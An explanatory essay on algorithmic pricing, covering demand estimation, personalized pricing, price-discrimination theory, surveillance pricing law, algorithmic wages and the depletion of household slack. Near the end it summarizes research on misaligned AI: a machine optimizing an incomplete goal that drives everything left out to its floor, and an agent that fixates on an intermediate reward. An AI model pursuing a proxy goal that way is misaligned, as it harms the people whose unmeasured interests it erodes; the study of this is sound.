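# Pricing algorithms and the limits of what customers and social systems will bear

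## What pricing algorithms maximize and the limits they meet

Pricing algorithms are computer programs that set or recommend prices, usually by estimating from data how buyers will respond to each possible price. Airlines pioneered them, and hotels, retailers, landlords and ride-hailing companies have followed. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau, reports that more than 60 companies sell such software in the country.

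Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 52 million customers in Europe, uses a pricing algorithm to pick discounts during sales events. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, report that in 23 trials it raised profit by about 6% over the company's earlier mix of software and manual pricing. The gain could have come from discounting the articles that needed it, or from finding shoppers who would accept a smaller discount. It is similarly unclear whether software that sets rents, fees and renewal terms by trying prices and keeping the most profitable ones ends up charging the most that people will accept, and who gains or loses if it does. Many such systems, each working for its own firm, could also together use up the reserves that households and public institutions need.

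### How a pricing system arrives at a price

People at the firm choose the goal, and the choice can turn the answer around. Ganti, Sustik and colleagues (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing*, describe a system from Walmart's research arm that forecasts how many units of an item will sell at the current price. It also estimates the item's price elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. From these two numbers it predicts sales at any nearby price:

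predicted sales = f × (1 + γ × (p − p₀) / p₀)

Here f is the forecast at the current price p₀, γ is the elasticity and p is the price under consideration. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of shoes a day at $20, with an elasticity of −2. Under the formula, revenue is highest at $15, where the shop sells 150 pairs and takes in $2,250 instead of $2,000. Now suppose the customers and the demand estimate stay the same, but the goal is profit and each pair costs the shop $12. The best price is then $21, where the shop sells 90 pairs at a markup (price minus the cost of supplying one more unit) of $9, and profit rises from $800 to $810. At $15, profit would be only $450.

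Zalando's pricing system maximizes a weighted sum of long-term profit and sales value after returns and tax. Managers pick the weight, and the more they put on sales value, the deeper the discounts. They also wanted the system to attract and keep customers, but it works article by article, so Birr and colleagues used sales value to represent that aim. A proxy objective is a measurable goal used in place of everything its owner or society cares about, and the optimizer gives no weight to whatever the proxy leaves out. In the trials overall, profit rose while sales and revenue stayed roughly level, so customers as a group did not spend more. Much of the 6% profit gain probably came from better choices about which articles to discount, though some shoppers could still have received smaller discounts.

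The demand estimate is usually the weak point. If an item's price has hardly changed, past sales reveal little about how buyers would respond to a different price, and Ganti and colleagues found that many items had shown fewer than five distinct prices over several months. Firms therefore run experiments in which they show different prices to comparable customers, or alternate prices over time, and compare the sales. In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, Light and Wang (2026) cite an experiment on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba that involved more than 100 million customers.

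New sales figures then change the demand estimate, which yields a new best price, and that price produces more sales figures. Some tools repeat this cycle monthly and others minute by minute, according to documents that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) obtained from six firms that supply pricing technology and advice. Several of those firms claimed that their tools supported revenue growth of 2–5%. Simpler systems follow fixed rules, such as raising the price once sales pass a certain number, until a person changes the rules.

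Firms tend to roll out a pricing model quickly once it wins a trial. *Choice Modeling and Pricing for Scheduled Services* (2025) reports that a new pricing model beat the old one by 19% on the firm's chosen objective, and that the firm switched all its pricing to it shortly after the test. Both models worked within the same guardrails. Guardrails in the Walmart system included minimum and maximum prices and a cap on how far a price could move in a day, so some of the restraint in a price comes from limits that people set beforehand.

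Language models can run the same loop from written instructions. In the experiments of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), the model receives a prompt to explore pricing strategies with profit as its primary goal, and it keeps notes on its plans between rounds. Besides posted prices, a firm can use the loop to tune fees, renewal terms or auction rules, as Google did with its ad auctions.

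### Personalized prices, dynamic prices and shared software

A dynamic price changes with time, supply or demand and is the same for everyone at a given moment. The Competition Bureau gives the example of a ride that costs $15 on a quiet summer day and $30 on a rainy night when there is a concert. Zalando's discounted prices are also dynamic, since the software sets the discounts by article and market.

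A personalized price is one that a firm sets for a person or narrow group using data about them. Critics call the practice surveillance pricing. Besides different prices for the same product, the Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) counts showing a more expensive version to shoppers who seem willing to pay more, and raising the base price for everyone before giving unequal discounts. Firms often feed market data and customer data into the same program, which makes dynamic and personalized prices hard to separate in practice. Insurance and credit are a special case because the cost of serving customers depends on who they are.

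Personalized pricing is not new. Student and senior discounts are a mild form of it, and Li (2025), in *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, cites a BBC report from 2000 that Amazon's existing customers were paying more. But the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concedes that nobody knows clearly how widely businesses use it.

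The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords is the best-known example. The law forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting its recommendations, but it does not ban the software itself. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*.

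### Five buyers and one seller

Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would pay for a product. It depends on need and income as well as taste, so someone who would pay at most $3 may want the product more than someone who would pay $10. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over buyers.

Suppose five people would pay up to $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3 for a download that costs nothing to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same, $6 is the best price. Three people buy, the seller takes $18, and the buyers keep $4, $2 and nothing, a surplus of $6. A price of $8 or $4 would bring in only $16. With more information the seller can do better:

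| Pricing | Prices | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $6 | 3 | $18 | $6 |
| Top three split from bottom two | $6 and $3 | 5 | $24 | $7 |
| Top two split from bottom three | $8 and $3 | 5 | $25 | $6 |
| A price for each person | $10, $8, $6, $4, $3 | 5 | $31 | $0 |

Splitting the top three buyers from the bottom two hurts nobody. The top three still pay $6, and the other two, who had gone without, can now buy. But a seller who can choose where to split the buyers would separate the top two from the bottom three and earn $1 more. The buyers' total surplus then returns to $6, as under a single price, but the top two each pay $2 more than they did then and the third pays $3 less.

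Extraction means taking a larger share of the other side's surplus without giving more in return. Moving from two group prices to a personal price for each buyer is pure extraction, because the same five people get the same five downloads and the seller takes all the surplus they had kept. A $10 list price with private coupons for $2, $4, $6 and $7 would have exactly the same effect, and four of the five buyers would believe they had got a bargain.

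The FTC accepts the theory that a monopolist able to charge each customer the most they would pay would capture the whole consumer surplus. Real sellers capture less because, as the FTC notes, they judge willingness to pay imperfectly and in most cases face competitors.

Economists count surplus one purchase at a time, but slack depends on all the bills together. Slack is the spare money, time, capacity or goodwill that lets a person or institution absorb a shock. Losing $4 of surplus on a download barely reduces a buyer's slack, but losing a similar share of her surplus on rent, insurance and groceries could leave her with nothing for a car repair.

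### Five limits on what a firm can charge

A tolerance limit is the level of price or burden at which customers leave or protest, rivals undercut the firm, the law intervenes, or the system that bears the cost fails. A firm sees some of these outcomes much sooner and more clearly than others, and software that learns from sales data can respond only to those that appear in it.

The loss of customers is the first limit to show up in sales data. If a trial price puts buyers off, sales fall within days, and the comparison group shows by how much. The loss is harder to detect when someone buys today but gradually stops buying over the following year. Zalando's sales events last 6.2 days on average, and a test that ended with the event could not record such a gradual loss. The risk of losing customers also does little to protect people who are unlikely to leave. In a hypothetical case from the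 FTC staff, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional buyers who might stop coming, but not to its regular customers, who would buy anyway.

Protest takes longer because shoppers first have to learn that their prices are personalized, and each shopper sees only one price. Since November 10, 2025, New York has required many firms to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). Washington Post subscribers discovered through this disclosure law that an algorithm set their prices, and by June 2026 the newspaper faced a lawsuit alleging an unfair and deceptive practice (Novak, 2026, *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*). Sales can look healthy until a dispute like this begins. Complaints are also hard to use as data because angry customers rarely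 say what price they would have accepted.

Where prices are public, a rival's software can undercut a firm within hours. But a firm can see only some of its rivals' prices. In Light and Wang's example, an Amazon seller also competes with other platforms and with local shops whose prices are hard to track. These missing prices can distort the firm's estimate of demand. Suppose the shoe shop tests a higher price just when rivals it cannot observe raise theirs, perhaps because their software updates on the same schedule. Shoppers find nothing cheaper elsewhere, so sales dip only a little, and the shop estimates an elasticity of −1.25 instead of −2. Its calculated profit-maximizing price then rises from $21 to $24.

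Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, errors of this kind can cause prices to settle above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. The error disappears if sellers can see all their rivals' prices, and in some markets it pushes prices below the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also traces high prices to demand models that leave rivals out. So the price limit that rivals impose may be higher than it would be if every firm measured demand correctly.

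Law changes even more slowly. The FTC demanded information on surveillance pricing from eight companies in July 2024 but proposed an enforcement policy only in August 2026. The policy calls for disclosure because Congress has not given the agency power to ban personalized prices outright. States and cities have gone further. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026) counts over 60 US bills a year on data-driven pricing in 2025 and 2026, and the Consumer Federation of America lists Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey among the states that passed laws this year. In November the New York City Council moved to ban surveillance pricing, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). A firm that follows the news gets months of warning, but the warning does not appear in its sales data, so the software will keep recommending the old price until somebody enters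 the new rule as a constraint.

A firm's prices may take years to leave a household unable to cover its bills, or a public service without staff or money to spare, and the firm's data may never show it. Sales records show that a customer paid, but not whether the money came from a comfortable income or from emergency savings. In a demand estimate, a customer with nowhere else to go looks like one who values the product highly. Sales records also cannot show how often households become unable to pay their bills. When one does, the loss may fall on a landlord, a bank or a hospital, long after the firms whose charges used up the savings have booked the revenue.

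## Two views of learned prices: better matching or exploitation

Economists and consumer advocates disagree about how pricing software affects customers. On the matching view, software that learns from data brings prices closer to what each buyer can afford and each seller can supply, so more people get what they want. On the exploitation view, firms use the software to find customers who have little choice and charge them more. The dispute is mainly about personal data. A witness who attacked surveillance pricing before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) granted that changing prices in real time in response to demand can make a market work better for everyone.

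### The case for finer prices

Defenders of personalized prices point first to people who can't afford a single uniform price. In the five-buyer example, a second price of $3 let two such people buy and hurt nobody. Li reports that advocates of algorithmic pricing expect the same on a larger scale, with discounts letting people on low incomes afford better products. In The Week's *Retail* (2026), Josh Pauzé compares the practice to old-fashioned haggling and warns that a ban could also end useful discounts and loyalty programs. Mary Sullivan cites a field experiment in which 60% of customers received personal offers below the old uniform price.

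Prices that follow demand can also prevent shortages and waste. If fares stay the same when a concert lets out in the rain, more people want rides than there are drivers, and who gets a ride depends on luck. A higher fare brings out more drivers and leads some riders to wait. In a quiet week, a lower price can fill a hotel room or an apartment that would otherwise stand empty.

Defenders also expect rivals to bid prices down. Two competing firms that both know what every customer would pay may earn less than if neither knew. The argument goes back to *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988), which studied firms that can charge different prices to customers in different places.

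Suppose two gyms stand at opposite ends of a road, and each spends $10 a month to serve a member. Customers live evenly along the road, and each would pay $10 a month to avoid travelling its whole length. If each gym must charge everyone the same price, both charge $20. Suppose instead that both gyms know where every customer lives. A woman who lives a quarter of the way along would pay $5 more to use the near gym than the far one. The far gym will charge as little as $10 to win her, so the near gym can charge her at most $15. Someone halfway along pays $10, someone next door to a gym still pays $20, and the average price falls to $15. Nobody pays more than before, and the gyms' profit halves. The road can stand for any preference between two products, such as for one brand of phone over another.

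Both gyms would be better off if neither used the data, but if only one ignored it, that gym would lose members to the other. Thisse and Vives found that price discrimination by both firms was the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of policies from which neither firm would gain by switching on its own.

### When rivals fail to protect buyers

Rhodes and Zhou (2024) explain in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* that the result depends heavily on how customers are spread along the road. If most people live near the middle, a small price cut wins many of them, so the gyms compete hard even with uniform prices. Suppose the number of customers rises steadily from almost none beside each gym to a peak halfway along. The uniform price is then $15 instead of $20. Personalized prices don't change, because they depend only on each customer's distance from the two gyms. Under personalized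 pricing, the quarter of customers who live closest to a gym pay more than $15, and some pay almost $20, but the average price still falls to about $13.30.

Rhodes and Zhou prove that, under fairly general conditions, consumers as a whole gain from personalized pricing if everyone would have bought from some firm at uniform prices. They consider it more realistic that some people buy nothing, and in that case the result can reverse. When costs are high, some customers value only one firm's product at more than it costs to supply. That firm faces no competition for them, and with good enough data it can take their whole surplus. Consumers can also do worse when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. A large retailer with years of purchase records may well have data its rivals lack. But if new firms can enter freely, they find that personalized pricing benefits consumers.

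Loyal customers raise a similar problem. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) considers two firms that each have some captive customers, who will buy from nobody else, and that compete for the rest. For any given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when the firms can tell the two kinds of customer apart perfectly. The pharmacy that sends discount codes only to customers who might leave is trying to separate them in this way.

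### How the grouping of buyers divides the gains

A firm is in effect a monopolist towards its captive customers, and the effect of a monopolist's data depends on how it uses them to group buyers. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every possible result. Let u be the buyers' total surplus, π the seller's profit, π* the profit from the best single price, and w* the total gain if everyone who values the product above its cost gets one. Some grouping will produce any combination of u and π that meets three conditions:

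u ≥ 0,  π ≥ π*,  u + π ≤ w*

Buyers cannot lose overall, because nobody has to buy. The seller cannot earn less than π*, because it could ignore the data and charge the single price. The two sides cannot share more than the total gain. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in one of the original paper's secondary propositions, but the main theorem stands.

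In a 2013 version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues used an example that is easy to follow with 75 buyers. Fifteen of them would pay up to $1 for a product, fifteen up to $2, and so on up to $5, and the product costs nothing to supply. The best single price is $3. It brings in $135 from 45 buyers, who keep a surplus of $45, while 30 people go without. If everyone bought, the total gain would be $225. The seller can therefore earn anything from $135 to $225, and the buyers can keep anything from nothing to $90. This grouping gets them the full $90:

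| Group | Would pay $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $1 | $27 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $2 | $72 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $3 | $36 |

Group A has just enough people who value the product highly to make two prices equally profitable. At $1 all 27 people buy, and at $3 only nine do, but the seller takes in $27 either way. In group B, prices of $2 and $3 both bring in $72. If the seller picks the lower price each time, all 75 people buy, nobody pays more than $3, and the seller still earns $135.

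*The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) points out that buyers gain only if the seller breaks the ties in their favor. If the seller charges $3 in every group, it earns as much and the same 30 people again go without. Moving a few people who value the product highly out of the lower-priced groups would give the seller a small reason to prefer the lower prices, at little cost to buyers.

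The theorem shows that better information can either help or hurt a monopolist's customers. It does not predict which grouping a firm will choose, and a firm that wants profit has no reason to choose the one in the table, which earns it nothing extra. With enough data, it would group customers by the exact amount they would pay and take the whole $225. Bergemann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about companies that hold consumer data. A company that sells the data to sellers has an incentive to sell as much as possible. One that wanted to help consumers, perhaps because of regulatory pressure, could release just enough to produce a grouping like the one in the table. Doing so would require treating identical people differently. In the table, of the 15 people who would pay $5, three pay $1, eight pay $2 and four pay $3.

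Firms' data fall between no information and complete information about buyers, and in that range some ways of grouping buyers raise profit and also benefit buyers. Defenders of learned prices can therefore fairly say that profit and consumer benefit are compatible, but they need evidence from actual markets to show that the two occur together.

### Need, habit and ignorance

Critics argue that the data reveal much more than taste. The FTC staff study of January 2025 drew on documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and three other firms, which together had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers and online casinos. Some of the six firms' tools can record how a shopper moves the mouse, how much of a video she watches and what she leaves in her cart. The staff wrote that a company might infer her emotional state or sensitivity to price from such signals.

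In one of the study's hypothetical cases, a parent who picks fast delivery for infant formula may be in a rush and care less about price, and a retailer could show new parents more expensive baby thermometers first. In another, a dealership could infer from a touchscreen kiosk that a customer is buying a first car and probably knows little about the options, then promote particular loans and maintenance products. The parent would pay more because of urgency and the car buyer because of inexperience, just as the pharmacy's regular customers pay more out of habit.

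In *“Surveillance Pricing” Hurts Consumers, Incentivizes More Corporate Spying on Them*, Stanley (2025) imagines an airline that charges a woman more than other passengers for the same seat because she is desperate to get to a family funeral.

Defenders can answer that poorer customers can usually pay less, so they should get most of the discounts. That is plausible for things people can do without. With necessities, however, hardship can lead to higher prices, because someone without a car may be unable to reach a cheaper pharmacy and will keep buying at the nearest one after its prices rise. Spivack recommends stronger safeguards on data-driven pricing for essential products.

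The best objection to the critics is that they have given little evidence of what firms have done, as opposed to what firms could do. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish their study. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the staff had offered hypothetical cases in place of solid factual findings. The staff wrote that their work on prices was still under way, and some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices. Several firms did claim that their tools raised margins by 1–4%, but margins can also rise because costs fall. Ferguson's criticism is fair, because the study is good evidence that the tools exist and have many users but weak evidence about who has paid more because of them.

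### What people count as a fair price

Many people object to the practice itself, even where nobody has measured the harm. The senior counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, told Colorado legislators that people there "reasonably expect to pay the same prices as their neighbors", according to California Insider's *What to Know About Surveillance Pricing as States Crack Down on Usage*.

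Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, studied such expectations in telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver. When asked about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82% of respondents called it unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to raise the price of lettuce by 30 cents because the wholesale price had gone up by that much. In a related question, reprinted by McGraw Hill, 74% thought it unfair for a store to auction its last popular doll to the highest bidder.

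Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call dual entitlement. People think customers have a right to the terms they are used to and the firm has a right to its usual profit. The firm may therefore raise prices to protect its profit, but not just because customers now need the product more. The rule comes close to a ban on extraction, since the store's extra $5 comes from a customer who gets the same shovel.

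A reference price protects customers only if they know what it is, and a shopper who sees a personalized price usually does not. She can't tell whether a price of $8 is $2 off the usual price or $2 more than her neighbor pays. Rhodes and Zhou note that firms often send personalized prices as discounts, by email or through an app, to avoid a backlash. The surveys suggest this would work because people object less to losing a discount than to paying a surcharge. When a dealer charged $200 over list price for a car in short supply, 71% of people called it unfair, but only 42% objected when the dealer withdrew a $200 discount. Spivack recommends that firms measure personalized discounts from a real baseline price, and EPIC (2026) joined other groups in asking the FTC to make companies disclose surveillance pricing.

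Defenders have a good reply to the snow shovel survey. A store that keeps the price at $15 may sell out within the hour, leaving someone who badly needs a shovel unable to get one at any price. Kahneman and colleagues themselves quote the economist Arthur Okun on the waiting lists that form when firms hold down the prices of concert tickets and popular cars. People's rules of fairness also do little for the poor. When a landlord's costs had risen, 75% of people accepted a rent increase that would force a tenant on a fixed income to move. The rules also shift, because people judge a price by what is normal, and terms that at first seem unfair can become normal. So the surveys are a better guide to which price rises will cause protest than to which ones do harm.

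### Wages set by algorithm

Companies can use similar methods on the people they pay, by looking for the lowest wage a worker will accept. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) uses the term for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, with constantly changing formulas that draw on data about location, behavior, supply and demand. The term also covers decisions about who gets which job, since these affect a person's hourly earnings. Dubal, a law professor, spent several years studying ride-hail drivers in California.

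Dubal's main argument is that a company can calculate what it must pay to get a driver to do what it wants, while the driver can only guess how the company arrived at the figure. The drivers who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes a driver named Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus from Uber. In some other weeks he had received no bonus offer, although his friends had. Because their pay keeps changing, drivers have no settled wage to compare a new offer with.

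WFDD (2023), a public radio station, reported a test in which two brothers who drive for Uber opened the app in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more. Defenders could say that pay has to rise and fall to bring out drivers when passengers need them, but that would not explain this difference. It could have come from an estimate of what each brother would accept, or from a random pay experiment. Uber has denied that it varies prices by profiling users, and Dubal writes that there is no way to judge whether that is true.

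Dubal doubts that disclosure would help much, because the formulas keep changing and the companies hold most of the power. She instead proposes a ban that workers could not sign away. The case for a ban is strongest if pay depends on how little each person will accept. If pay mostly follows demand, a ban on varying it could leave passengers waiting on busy nights.

### The facts that divide the two sides

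Much of the dispute is about who pays more. Suppose a firm sold 100 tickets at $10, then split its customers into two groups and sold 90 tickets at $8 and 30 at $12. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows how to tell from such figures whether buyers gained, assuming that demand stayed the same and that the firm chose its prices to maximize revenue. At most 35 of the original buyers can be in the $12 group. If there were more, the firm could have sold over 125 tickets by charging everyone $8, and made more than the $1,000 it made at $10. So at least 65 people save $2 each, at most 35 lose up to $2 each, and buyers as a whole gain at least $60. If the firm had instead sold 40 tickets at $8 and 70 at $12, buyers would have lost at least $60.

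These totals do not show whether the people paying $12 are rich or poor. Researchers would need to know who was in each group, and firms seldom publish such records. The FTC has demanded that nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, explain how they use personal data to set prices, according to The Week.

The two sides also disagree about whether competition survives. Defenders' best case requires that rivals hold similar data and that most customers would switch for a better price. Researchers can check both conditions market by market. If one firm has far more data than its rivals, Rhodes and Zhou suggest that consumers might gain from a rule that made it share the data or stopped it from personalizing prices. Where rivals are evenly matched and nearly everyone buys, banning personalized prices would probably raise the average price.

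It also matters whether people can see the higher charge and avoid it. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) considers a monopolist whose customers cannot gain by posing as members of another group, and proves that none of them pays more than they would if the monopolist charged everyone the same price. A monopolist can charge some people more than that only if there are customers who would gain by posing as someone else but cannot. Disclosure could help some of them do so. A parent who learns that choosing fast delivery marks her as a rushed shopper can choose the slower option, unless she needs the baby formula that day.

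## The view that tolerated charges add up and use up slack

The arguments for and against finer prices mostly concern one market at a time. A third view starts from the household's whole budget. Each charge may be legal and the household may accept it, but together the charges can use up reserves that are not part of any firm's goal.

Suppose a household has $300 left at the end of each month. Its landlord, its insurer, its phone company and five other firms each try raising their price by $30 a month. Hardly any customers leave, so all eight firms keep the higher price, and the household now has $60 left. Saving for a $500 dental bill used to take it two months and now takes nine. None of the eight price experiments measured that change, though all of them may have been sound.

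Defenders of the higher prices can object that willingness to pay already reflects a household's savings. If the household cared more about its savings than about a streaming service, it would cancel the service. The objection is weaker for necessities such as rent and insurance, and weaker still when the increases come one at a time, because a household that accepts the first does not know that seven more are coming.

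### What slack is for

The idea of slack as a reserve goes back to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) quotes their definition of slack as the difference between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. Friedberg explains in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* that the coalition consists of people who compete with each other but also need each other. Slack can be cash, extra stock, idle machines or support staff. Even very successful organizations keep some, although conventional economic theory predicts that a firm in equilibrium will have none.

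Cyert and March thought that slack steadies an organization. In good years it absorbs money that would otherwise raise everyone's expectations, and in bad years it serves as an emergency fund. Suppose a supplier uses software and finds that a hospital will pay 5% more for its supplies. The hospital might cover the increase from cash it does not need, or it might leave nursing posts empty and struggle in the next bad flu season.

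The essayist Zvi Mowshowitz applied the idea to people's lives and defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behavior. A later essay defending this definition, *another look at slack*, illustrates "binding" with a law against sleeping under bridges. The law applies to rich and poor, but it binds only those who have nowhere else to sleep. People can escape a constraint if somebody removes it, if their resources protect them from it, or if they have other options. A higher bill reduces their resources. Firms can most safely raise the bills of customers with few options, so those customers can end up short of resources as well as options.

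The essay also points out that extra resources do not always add slack, because slack depends on the tightest constraint. Money locked in a pension, for example, cannot pay next week's rent. The dollar total of a household's charges is therefore only a rough guide to how much slack it has lost.

### Why no single firm leaves the reserves alone

Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) imagines a planet where a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shielded animals need 1% more food, so between flares the unshielded animals outcompete them. When the next flare comes, hardly any animal has a shield and nearly all of them die. The species would have been saved if all its animals had kept their shields, but no animal can gain by keeping one alone. A firm that decides not to charge a household an extra $30 is in a similar position, because it cannot stop another firm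 from charging the $30.

Alexander argues that slack can survive if groups compete with each other and each group has rules that bind its members. Universities, for example, compete to be known for excellent research, which gives them a reason to offer tenure and so free scholars to work on problems that may take ten years. But a landlord, an insurer and a phone company do not form a group that prospers when their shared customers have more slack. A government comes closest to that role, since it can make rules for all of them.

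A simple model shows how the problem grows with the number of firms. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Suppose N firms draw on the same system, such as a town's households or a public service. Each takes a share x of what the system has, and the total is X. The system survives with probability 1 − X, and if it fails, nobody gets anything. One firm can therefore expect to take:

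x × (1 − X)

If a firm takes slightly more, it gains in proportion to the chance of survival, 1 − X. It also makes failure slightly more likely, and so loses in proportion to its own take, x. The firm does best where this gain and loss are equal, at x = 1 − X. When every firm does this, X = Nx, so x = 1/(N + 1).

| Firms | Each takes | Total taken | Chance of survival | Expected total take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
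| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |

Each of the nine firms takes only a fifth of what a single firm would, so each could truthfully call its charge modest. Yet the system is far more likely to fail than it would be with a single firm, and the nine together earn less than that firm would.

Four firms would do better to take 0.125 each, for a total of 0.5, because each could then expect 0.0625 instead of 0.04. But if three of them kept to this, the fourth could raise its share to 0.3125 and expect about 0.098. The others could then expect only about 0.039 each, slightly less than they could expect without an agreement. So the firms would need some way to enforce the limit.

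These firms know exactly how much risk they are creating, and they lose everything if the system fails. Firms that learn only from their own sales would have even less reason to stop. But the result depends on every extra charge adding to the risk. If the system were safe up to a known limit, the firms could stop there. The system would not collapse, but it would have no reserve left for a shock from elsewhere.

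### One platform and many small changes

A single company can also wear down its customers' goodwill through a long series of changes. *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024) describes how online platforms decay, a process Doctorow named "enshittification". A platform first treats its users well. Once they are locked in, it treats them worse to benefit the businesses that pay it. Krugman's *The General Theory of Enshittification* quotes Doctorow's description of the last stage, in which the platform mistreats those businesses too, keeps the value for itself, and then dies.

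In the WPR interview *From Amazon to Facebook and Google, here’s how platforms can ‘decay’*, Doctorow adds that digital services let a company make tiny, hard-to-notice changes to the deal it offers. By the end of this process, users and businesses get only as much value as the owner thinks will keep them from leaving. The platform is then operating at the limit of what they will tolerate, and an owner who slightly misjudges that limit could lose many of them at once.

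Doctorow blames a lack of competition, since platforms could buy their rivals or use predatory pricing to keep them out. But a platform that controls all the charges has more reason for restraint than nine separate firms, because it bears the whole loss if it charges too much. In the illustrative model, a single firm takes much less than nine firms take in total, though it still accepts a 50% chance of failure.

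Economists have accepted some of this account and disputed the rest. Belleflamme, in *“Enshittification”, Explained*, agrees that platforms have to be good to users at the start but finds the later stages questionable. Krugman thinks the pattern is real but not new. Doctorow's stages usefully describe how a company could use up goodwill step by step, but they don't show how many platforms reach the last stage, or how many stop earlier because staying popular is more profitable.

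### What happens to things a goal leaves out

A theorem from AI research covers a broader version of the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose goal mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each feature;
- all the features draw on limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another;
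- each feature has a floor, below which it cannot fall;
- the goal never changes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal will be at its floor. If a missing feature were still above its floor, the machine could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature that its goal includes, so it would not have settled yet.

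Whether this is bad for the person depends on how much the missing features matter. Suppose a is what a firm's software measures, such as revenue, b is its customers' reserves, and the true value of the outcome is ln(a) + ln(b). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows, so an extra unit of a or b is worth most when there is little of it. The two must add up to 10, neither can fall below 1, and the software maximizes only a.

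| a (counted) | b (not counted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |

The software does good from (2, 8) to (5, 5), because revenue is scarce and reserves are plentiful. Anyone who evaluated it then would correctly conclude that it was helping. Past (5, 5) it does harm, and by (8, 2) the whole gain is gone. The firm's own figures show only that a keeps rising.

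How bad things can get depends on the floor. If b could fall to 0.01 instead of 1, the true value would end at −2.30. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem states exactly when such losses have no limit. Let U(s) be the person's well-being in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the resources are sufficient for s. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

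is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Put loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then any goal that leaves something out will eventually push well-being below any level you care to name, provided that the floor of a missing feature is low enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete goal that a machine can pursue to the end without such a loss. Diminishing returns of the kind in the example are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions.

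Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the system's goal. Overall value rises at first, then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

One remedy they consider is to forbid the machine from changing anything its goal leaves out. In the example with a and b, that would keep reserves at 8. But all 10 units are already in use, so a would also stay at 2, and the software would achieve nothing unless it found resources that nobody was using.

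The other remedy is for people to keep checking the results and updating the goal. A person who stopped the software at (5, 5) would keep all the benefit. The paper proves that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the software wastes nothing it takes and does not change the world too fast for people to respond. Managers who check the right figures every week might respond fast enough, but legislators who take years to respond to software that changes prices every few minutes probably would not.

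A later theorem suggests that adding the missing features to the goal may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate step to reach a valuable goal, which it can reach only rarely. If the designers give the step as little as 5% of the goal's reward, the agent's best policy is to stay at the step forever. A company that treats this quarter's revenue as an end, instead of a means to a lasting business, could make the same mistake. However, the example is built to show that small errors can do great damage, and does not imply that they usually do.

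### Which assumptions the replies deny

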